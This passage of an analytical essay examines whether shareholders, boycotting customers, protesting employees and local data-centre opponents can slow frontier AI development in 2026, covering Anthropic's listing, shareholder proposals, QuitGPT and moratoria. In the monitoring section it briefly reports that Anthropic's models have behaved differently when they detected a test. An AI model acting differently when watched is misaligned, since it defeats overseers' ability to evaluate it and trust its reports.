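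The SEC was unlikely to agree, because it can stop a sale if the prospectus is false or incomplete but doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment. Anthropic had to state on its prospectus cover that the SEC had neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. Scherer mainly objected that the business was too risky, and Anthropic had disclosed the commitments that made it risky. The shares began trading 17 days later.

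Index funds do pass this risk to pension savers, but Anthropic's listing added less to it than campaigners suggested. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, or 1.8% of the roughly $70 trillion American stock market. But index funds usually weight a company by only the shares that the public can trade. At first these were mainly the 980 million shares in the offering, worth about 0.14% of the market. A teacher with $200,000 in a fund tracking the whole market would hold around $270 of Anthropic stock at first, rising to at most about $3,700 as insiders become free to sell.

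A wider crash would hurt her much more. If AI companies make up 30% of her fund and lose half their value, she loses $30,000. But her fund already held Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so blocking Anthropic's IPO would have prevented very little of that loss. Her savings also give her a reason to oppose a law that would sink AI shares, though most of that reason existed before Anthropic listed.

### A price on every delay

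A daily share price makes bad publicity more costly to a company's owners. King and Soule's more cautious estimate is that a protest lowers a company's share price by 0.4%, which for Anthropic would mean a loss of about $5 billion in market value. But investors would probably react far more strongly to a long pause in training. In Luders's terms, a listing raises both the disruption cost (the loss from protest) and the concession cost (the loss from giving in), and it may raise the concession cost more when the demand is to halt training.

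Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, similarly told NPR that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press the company.

Dario Amodei responded to such doubts on the day of the listing by saying that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". Taken literally, that includes pressure from protesters.

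Some evidence supports Amodei's assurance. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology in response. Anthropic is still fighting the resulting national security designation in court. In their letter to investors, the founders also say the company lost revenue by holding back its most capable model until it had built safeguards. But the company made both decisions before it had public shareholders. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other firms don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Courts usually treat a general assurance like Amodei's as too vague to sue over, so outsiders can't do much if he breaks it.

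Anthropic's defenders reply that its shareholders can't force it to put profit ahead of safety. Gadinis (2026) sets out the argument. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors must focus solely on shareholders' wealth unless their company is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. Most of Anthropic's directors also owe their seats to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so they could put safety first and keep those seats even if the share price fell.

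The founders' special share is a good answer to the fear of a shareholder revolt, since no hostile bidder or activist fund can win control while it lasts. But it doesn't protect against pressure from suppliers, staff or the founders' own fortunes. It shuts out even a church or union that buys shares to demand more caution, and it protects whatever the founder wants. SpaceX, for example, which Musk controls even more tightly, used its prospectus to promote an "Unhinged" voice mode for its chatbot, Grok.

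Gadinis worries more about monitoring. In scandals from Enron to the crypto exchange FTX, insiders knew about the trouble well before anyone outside. But Anthropic admits that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them. If the company's staff miss a failure, a duty to disclose what they know won't reveal it.

### The right to ask for a vote

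Shareholders in a listed company can also file a *shareholder proposal*, a resolution for a vote at the annual meeting. It is usually advisory, so the board can ignore it even if it passes. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, the company must normally print the proposal on the ballot it sends to all shareholders. The proposer must have held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three. The company may leave out proposals on certain grounds, including that they interfere with its ordinary business, which is an obvious objection to a proposal to stop training a model.

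Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading can't file a shareholder proposal until November 2027, realistically for the 2028 meeting. Investors who bought before the listing may qualify sooner.

The rule may not last that long. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could exclude a shareholder proposal, but in November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing most of these requests. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of those reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

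On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and that states and companies should decide the matter (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). Without the rule, a shareholder whose company refused to print her proposal could pay to send her own ballot to all shareholders, or raise the proposal at the meeting, but by then most shareholders have already voted by proxy, which means authorising someone else to vote for them. The SEC would also let management use more of those proxies to vote on her proposal as it chose, unless the shareholders had opted out.

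Opponents could sue to stop the change, and some investors fear that states would compete to attract companies by offering shareholders the fewest rights (Webb and Gambetta, 2026, *SEC shareholder proposal changes*).

### How AI proposals have done

The number of shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time in 2026, but Glass Lewis calculates that average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. In 2024, soon after the Hollywood strikes, AFL-CIO proposals asking for reports on AI use had won about 43% of the vote at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple.

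Insiders' votes hide much of the support that other shareholders give to shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates them by assuming that insiders cast all 8.36 billion of their Class B votes against every shareholder proposal. A proposal asking for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data used to train its AI won 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 12.2%. Without the Class B votes, it won an estimated 37.6% of the remaining 4.01 billion.

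| 2026 proposal | All votes | Outside holders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee oversee AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on AI training data | 10.2% | About a quarter |
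| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | A majority |
| Amazon: effect of AI on climate targets | 18.4% | One class of share |

Founder control is only one reason these proposals fail. Most outside shareholders voted against each AI proposal in the table, though nearly all of Alphabet's outside shareholders wanted every share to carry an equal vote. No one used an AI proposal to ask a company to train fewer or smaller models. The most popular one at Alphabet and Meta came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that objects to how AI companies obtain and use data. Glass Lewis concludes that investors won't override a board unless the proposer has found a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

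Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. A company may exclude a repeat proposal that won less than 5% at its last vote, and the threshold rises to 15% after two votes and 25% after three. If Alphabet's insiders always vote against, proposals there need about 16%, 47% and 78% of the outside vote, respectively, to clear these thresholds. Alphabet could exclude the training-data proposal in 2027 because it won less than 15% at its second vote, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists it as able to return that year.

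Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, notes that companies can feel pressure to take shareholder proposals seriously even though they aren't binding. Some companies make a deal with the proposer, who withdraws the proposal before any vote, so vote results understate what proposals achieve. But it is hard to find examples involving frontier AI in which a proposal changed what a company did.

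*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits only one of that year's ten proposals with influencing the company. The United Church of Canada's pension plan wanted the board's audit committee to take formal responsibility for AI, and Alphabet replied that it had created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025. That committee more likely resulted from a lawsuit that pension funds had brought against Alphabet's leaders over antitrust violations. To settle it, Alphabet agreed in mid-2025 to create such a committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, which is more than any AI proposal has won from the company.

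### What SpaceX took away

SpaceX has made that kind of lawsuit nearly impossible for its shareholders. It is incorporated in Texas, where a company may set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. When SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, the combined company was worth about $1.25 trillion, so 3% would be $37.5 billion. In Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated, one share is usually enough.

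SpaceX has also made it hard for investors to sue over fraud. Its rules send disputes first to the Texas Business Court, which has to turn away claims under the main federal law against securities fraud because only federal courts can hear them. The rules then send those claims to private arbitration (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*). Shareholders can't bring a class action in any court or arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). A saver who has lost $2,000 is unlikely to pay a lawyer to pursue the claim alone. No court has yet tested these terms, but lawyers expect challenges (Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*).

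A SpaceX shareholder needs $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to force a vote on a proposal, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*. As controlled companies, SpaceX and Anthropic can also go without a majority of independent directors and independent committees on pay and nominations. SpaceX doesn't plan to have an independent majority. Only holders of its ten-vote shares can remove Musk, and he controls most of those shares. He can also vote 1.3 billion shares that he will keep only if SpaceX meets targets such as settling a million people on Mars, The Texas Lawbook reports.

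In May 2026, before the sale, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the head of California's biggest public pension fund, who together oversee more than $1 trillion, asked Musk to drop these terms. They pointed out that their funds track stock indexes and would have to own SpaceX anyway (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). This meant they couldn't credibly threaten not to buy shares. Fortune (2026) found that the prospectus SpaceX published a week later contained every provision they had criticised.

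### OpenAI waits

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for an IPO in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment". Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that he said OpenAI first had to work out what safety would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate. Garfinkle (2026) adds in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that market conditions weren't the reason for the delay.

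*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that public fear of AI had risen sharply in the days before Altman spoke. Campaigners may therefore have contributed to the delay, along with the researchers and executives whose warnings had caused much of the alarm. But Altman's explanation is also flattering, and outsiders can't check it against the other information OpenAI would have had to disclose in an IPO.

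Altman postponed selling shares but did not postpone training a model. Until OpenAI lists its shares, the public won't see its audited accounts or its own statement of the risks it faces.

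## Can customers and employees do what outside shareholders cannot?

Founders can outvote an AI firm's shareholders, but customers can still refuse to pay for its chatbot and employees can refuse to work. In 2026 many in both groups tried to use that power. They won some promises about military use, but much less on the pace of development.

### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began in response to public records showing that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. In its early weeks, the campaign had about 17,000 pledges from people who had cancelled ChatGPT or said they would, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

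It grew much faster at the end of February, when the government broke with Anthropic over military use of its models and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to those Anthropic wanted, but many users saw OpenAI as taking work that a rival had refused on principle.

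By early March, QuitGPT claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription or just sharing a boycott message (Farrant (2026), *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). By June it claimed four million. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the campaign based this figure on website signatures, social media share counts and "credible app usage data", none of which is a count of lost customers.

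The organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing, that they had directly caused more than 200,000 people to cancel their subscriptions. Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine* reports this figure without having verified it. If each of those people had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI lost $48 million a year. Its computing commitments average about $175 billion a year, so the lost subscriptions would have paid for roughly two and a half hours of computing. The organisers also say they cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but this can only be a guess because OpenAI has no share price.

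*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports independent data from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on Saturday 28 February, rising 295% in a day. Daily American users fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday.

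Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 March at about three times their normal level and had fallen back towards the average by June. In May ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users faster than any app before it (Huang 2026, in *State of AI 2026*).

Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and many of the people who deleted it had never paid. YipitData, which tracks purchases through emailed receipts, followed 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% were still active. Some of the others would have left anyway, so OpenAI probably lost well under a fifth of these customers to the boycott, although the receipts miss some cancellations.

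Still, OpenAI did make a concession. On 2 March, Altman wrote that the Pentagon deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to add protections against surveillance to the contract, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*. The promise can't be credited to the boycott alone, because OpenAI was also facing criticism from the press and its own staff in the same few days. But it came very quickly and addressed one of the campaign's complaints.

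QuitGPT wants OpenAI's executives to stop funding Trump and the industry's super PACs, and it wants the company to refuse mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. None of these demands would slow AI development. "We are not an anti-AI movement," its organisers told Psst.org.

### Where the customers went

Huang writes that many of those who left ChatGPT appear to have switched to Claude. YipitData also followed 2,439 people who had been paying for both services in December. By June, 24.7% of them paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes Claude's growth to new products and viral marketing as well as the Pentagon dispute. By Lee's figures, Claude had already climbed about 100 places in Apple's App Store rankings in the four weeks before the dispute reached a crisis.

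Someone who objects to OpenAI's politics gets what they want by switching. Someone who wants slower AI development may get almost nothing. If *N* people cancel subscriptions costing *P* a year, and a fraction *s* of them buy a rival's subscription at the same price, the industry as a whole loses

*N* × *P* × (1 − *s*).

If 200,000 people each stop paying OpenAI $240 a year, it loses $48 million a year. Assuming 60% of them switch to Claude at the same price, Anthropic gains $28.8 million and the industry as a whole loses $19.2 million. The boycott could still improve conduct by showing firms that customers will reward a refusal, but Anthropic can spend the added revenue on training larger models.

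Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, proposes boycotting the whole field. In September, Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that companies were admitting to dangers they had no plan to control. He thinks extinction is unlikely but worries about pathogens, wars and attacks on infrastructure, and wants a pause until AI systems are reliable. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying it is time to make a deal with China.

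A boycott of every firm would stop the leakage but lose the ease that made QuitGPT popular. The organisers quote the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who says the most effective boycotts are "narrow" and "easy". Quitting ChatGPT was easy largely because Claude and Google's Gemini do much the same things. People who gave up all three would lose the service altogether and still couldn't avoid AI completely. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking and maps.

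### When the customer is a company

Business customers are harder to move, mainly because the people who object rarely make the decision. An accountant who dislikes OpenAI can cancel her own subscription but not her employer's, and the manager who can cancel it will mostly compare price and quality. Switching may also require the company to retest all the software it built around one model. Contracts are a lesser obstacle, since most of Anthropic's business customers can cut back or leave at short notice. Outsiders often don't know which model a company uses, so they can't threaten to boycott the company over it.

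Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, notes that firms selling to consumers are more exposed to public opinion than firms selling to businesses. A consumer boycott would therefore hurt Anthropic less than OpenAI if Anthropic relies more on business customers.

Universities are a promising exception because their students and staff can press them directly. One QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organisers say is worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,000 people paying $20 a month would spend that much. Students used the same approach against Fruit of the Loom in 2009, but they had the support of nearly a hundred universities.

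### Why employees matter more

Losing 200,000 subscribers barely affects OpenAI's budget, but about 770 employees got its chief executive reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave. Belfield uses bargaining theory to explain this power, which depends on how much the firm loses if the two sides can't agree and how easily the employee can bear her own losses. A leading AI researcher is hard to replace and can find another job within days. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once advised researchers to "vote with their feet" for this reason.

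The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit*, which here means quitting, from *voice*, which means staying and trying to change the firm. Voice is stronger when managers believe exit may follow.

Outside movements can't call a strike at a company where they have no members, but they can give employees arguments, legal help and somewhere else to work. QuitGPT says it has worked with several groups of tech workers, some of whom talked of leaving their jobs to join it. Researchers elsewhere can also refuse to cooperate. In April 2018, 50 of them pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected that its new centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon promised not to develop such weapons.

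### Google's weapons pledge

The best-known employee protest over AI took place at Google in spring 2018. In March, staff and the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By April, about 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In October, it also withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract.

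Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, citing global competition for AI leadership. A year later Google was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Project Maven had meanwhile continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. The protest changed what Google did for several years but did not stop the military from getting the technology.

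Google's employees had much less success against Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices. Pi and colleagues point out that the Nimbus contract bars Google from withdrawing its services. Maven, by contrast, was a small contract about to expire, so Google could drop it cheaply.

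In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both firms to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The employees thought the Pentagon was playing the firms against each other, a tactic they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, though it said its contract had limits like Anthropic's.

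### How employees fare in other disputes

Pi and colleagues collected 43 disputes, and by a count of their table, employees, unions or professional groups took part in 14. As a rough comparison, institutions abandoned the disputed system in seven of those 14 (50%) and in nine of the other 29 (31%).

This is weak evidence that employees make the difference, because the cases are few and well known. Five of the seven successes also involved schools, hospitals or a helpline, where the institution could easily go back to what it had done before. When Britain dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers in 2020, it used teachers' assessments instead. Only the other two, Maven and Apple's plan to scan users' photos for child abuse, involved a large technology company.

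Demands to stop frontier development were less successful. Pi and colleagues record no substantive result from the 2023 letter in which many AI researchers asked for a six-month pause, or from an activist's hunger strike against Anthropic. They suggest that campaigners who challenge a firm's core business over harm that hasn't happened yet should first gather evidence and win procedural safeguards.

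### A letter the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier firms published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 the next. The signers warned that companies may be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to help build tools that could slow development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

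The open letter from frontier lab employees is an unusual protest letter because Dario Amodei signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees risked little by signing something their chief executive had signed. The letter didn't ask their companies to stop anything, or say what the employees would do if the government ignored them. By contrast, OpenAI staff made a demand in 2023 and threatened to leave.

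But the letter gave legislators evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common among the people building it. Over a thousand employees also learned from it who else agreed with them, which they would need to know before trying anything riskier together.

### Quit or stay?

Jacob Coxon took a bigger risk on 9 September, when he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), so he gave them up.

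Researchers had left AI firms with similar warnings before, but when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, prominent colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with him (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Marcus based his case for a boycott on Hubinger's post. Coxon's resignation drew attention to the warning, and Hubinger's agreement made it hard to dismiss as the view of one unhappy employee.

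*AISN #81* reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, though executives' own calls for a slowdown added to it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). After Coxon resigned, Joe Benton decided to explain publicly why he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

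On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier firms. In *Bengio* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, he admitted that he had long played down the dangers of his own research because he loved it, which he called motivated reasoning. If he is right that people come to believe whatever lets them continue, employees who stay to restrain a company may gradually stop trying.

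The main argument against Bengio's advice is that the company would lose the people most likely to restrain it. Suppose a firm has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom would refuse to work on a system they thought unsafe. If 150 of those 200 leave and the firm replaces them with typical recruits, a fifth of whom would also refuse, it would have 80 such people. The firm would lose some months of work, but a later revolt would have fewer than half as many supporters.

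The effect of a resignation also depends on what the employee worked on. Development slows a little when an engineer who trains models quits. A safety researcher's departure slows safety research, but it
slows development only if the firm won't release a model without her tests. After the leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence left in May 2024, the company disbanded the team and went on building models.

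Employees who leave can also speed up the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and started what is now one of its strongest competitors. Benton's move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, is less likely to have this effect. People who join such organisations can still use what they know to restrain the firms, provided the firms give them access.

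Bengio's advice therefore seems strongest for people who build more capable models but have no influence over how the firm uses them. It is weakest for someone like Hubinger, whose public warnings carry more weight while he still works at an AI company.

### What $232 billion does to dissent

NPR estimates Anthropic employees' equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Most may hold far less. If the total includes the founders' shares, which were worth about $163 billion at the close of the first day of trading, the other employees hold only $69 billion. Early employees probably have far more of that than recent ones. If 300 early employees held half of the $69 billion, they would average $115 million each, and the remaining 5,000 or so would average about $7 million.

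Companies normally hand over such shares in stages, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not yet *vested*, or become hers. Suppose a long-serving employee has $8 million in vested shares and $3 million still to vest. Before the listing she was rich mostly on paper, but now she can sell her vested shares, give up the $3 million and live comfortably. The listing gives a new colleague with nothing vested and $3 million to come a strong reason to wait, because she would lose all of it by quitting.

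Even an employee who quits might not speak out, because a public warning could reduce the value of her shares. If the first employee keeps her $8 million in Anthropic stock and her warning lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $400,000. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day, so for now most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

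OpenAI once used equity to discourage criticism more directly. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing even their vested shares. It dropped the policy after journalists exposed it. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that in June 2024 a group of former employees said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. At least one former employee had refused to sign even though he expected it to cost him most of his wealth. His case and Coxon's show that money doesn't silence everyone, but there is no way to know how many people kept quiet.

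The coming months could provide better evidence. If unvested shares keep employees from leaving, resignations should jump just after large blocks of shares vest or can be sold. If wealth also frees people to object, more of those who leave should criticise the company or join its critics, rather than retire or found start-ups. The best comparison would be between people who did similar jobs but joined a few months apart, since the rising share price made some much richer than others, largely by luck. An anonymous survey could test whether employees with more unsold stock hide more of their worries in public.

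Employees may not keep their bargaining power for long, however much money they have. That power depends on their being hard to replace, and the frontier firms are trying to automate AI research. If the firms succeed, a walkout by most of the research staff might delay a new model by days rather than months. Employees who want to use their bargaining power against recursive self-improvement would have to act before it works.

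## Can local opposition to data centres slow AI development?

A firm that automated all its research would still need somewhere to put its computers. The largest new data centres cover hundreds of acres and use as much electricity as a city, and many need a lot of water for cooling. County boards, utility commissions and state agencies decide whether to approve these uses. Controlling most of a firm's shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, doesn't give anyone a vote in those decisions.

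Most people who fight data centres aren't trying to slow AI, and a developer who loses one site can look for another.

### Where opponents can stop a project

Zoning approval is usually the first step in building a data centre. Developers like cheap farmland near power lines, and the local government often has to rezone that land before anyone can build. In October 2025, the planning board voted against Project Jarvis, a $13.5 billion data centre proposed near Port St. Lucie, Florida. Its developers withdrew the following February, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI, according to Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026).

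The site also needs power. State utility commissions generally decide which new lines and power stations customers will pay for, and the grid operator decides when a data centre can connect. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that developers and others had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts in Texas by August. That is roughly five times the most power the Texas grid has ever delivered at once. Most of this demand will never exist, because developers often apply in several places and build in one.

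Opponents can also challenge tax relief. In July the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, along with agreed payments in place of ordinary taxes. McCauley (2026) explains in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that residents submitted 425 signatures against each of the two ordinances, which forced a referendum on 1 December. Rejecting the bonds would not prohibit the data centre, but the developer would have to finance it another way.

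A moratorium stops every large project in an area at once. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose one. It applies to data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere in the world, voted to pause new applications.

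Texas shows how quickly a state can impose and lift a moratorium on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to become the "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026, with an election approaching, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until they had completed an audit. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). Abbott lost the election. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that the state's regulators were reviewing permits again by 18 November, about eight weeks after the permit pause began. His successor also promised some kind of slowdown, so the pause may return.

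### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres on nearly every measure. McCauley counts 47 measures in the year to 13 November, of which 46 went against the industry.

The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected a measure by 325 votes to 105. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. Residents didn't vote on whether to have a data centre. The measure wouldn't have affected the one that the developer Applied Digital was already building there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood,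 2026). Campaigners told the Minot Daily News that a campaign against the measure played a major role in its defeat (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

Harwood's opponents also started late. One of them says in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) that residents heard about the project only about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer that July.

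Opponents won nearly every vote, but the places that voted were not a random sample, since a town that is happy to have a data centre rarely holds a ballot on restricting one. The results show that opponents usually win where they are organised enough to force a vote, but not that 98% of American towns would refuse a data centre.

### How much building has opposition stopped?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes a running total of data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It counted 48 in 2025, worth $156 billion in total, according to Fortune (2026). Heatmap News and Relae, a climate company, publish running totals of cancellations only. The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in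 2026* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | – |
| January–March | Heatmap News | Cancelled | At least 20 | $41.7 billion | At least 3.5 GW |
| April–June | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | – |
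| July–September | Relae, in McLaren | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | – |
| July–September | Heatmap News | Cancelled | – | About $130 billion | – |
| January–September | Heatmap News | Cancelled | – | At least $260 billion | – |

The trackers' totals for the third quarter differ by a factor of two, so no single total is very reliable. Heatmap thinks its own is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. It also finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled.

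Computing power depends more on gigawatts than on dollars. Heatmap's figures for the first quarter work out at about $12 billion per gigawatt, so $260 billion would be about 22 gigawatts. But some developers include the chips in their estimates, which can raise the cost to around $50 billion per gigawatt. If all developers did this, $260 billion would be only about 5 gigawatts.

For comparison, the research firm Sightline Climate found in February that developers planned to complete 16 gigawatts worldwide in 2026 (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of that showed no sign of construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026), leaving about 5 gigawatts visibly under way. So in one quarter, American opponents cancelled an amount equal to most of what the world was then building for 2026.

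That comparison overstates the opponents' effect, because many of the cancelled projects were only plans and would have opened years later. Builders are also working on much more than the sites due in 2026. S&P Global reports that about 55 gigawatts of capacity is in the early stages of construction at North American sites with their own power. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the cancellations and moratoria as real but finds that builders are still starting a growing number of projects.

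### What a year's delay does

About 12 of the gigawatts due in 2026 were in the United States, according to KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026). Suppose the country plans to add that much every year, and opponents delay 3.5 gigawatts by a year. The delay removes 3.5 ÷ 12, or 29%, of the year's planned growth. In general, if *D* is the delayed capacity and *G* is the planned growth in a year, the industry falls behind its plan by

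12 × *D* / *G* months,

or three and a half months here.

If the delayed sites open a year later and opponents then delay another 3.5 gigawatts, the industry stays three and a half months behind. If opponents cancel 3.5 gigawatts every year and nobody replaces it, the industry is seven months behind after two years and ten and a half after three. Cancellations therefore slow the industry much more than delays do, provided that developers don't build the same capacity elsewhere. If they replace two-thirds of it on time, each year's cancellations set the industry back only about five weeks.

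Local opponents stopped 3.5 gigawatts of proposed data centres in a single quarter. At that pace they would stop 14 gigawatts in a year, more than the whole country's planned growth. Construction still kept rising, so developers must be proposing far more than they expect to build.

A computing shortfall would probably affect research as well as customers. Suppose the industry starts the year with 30 gigawatts and ends it with 38.5 instead of the planned 42, a shortfall of 8%. Anthropic has been spending about 80% of its computing budget on research. If it also had 8% less computing than planned and wanted to protect all of that research, it would have to cut its service to customers by about 40%. It would more likely train somewhat smaller models, or train them later.

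### Moving to a friendlier place

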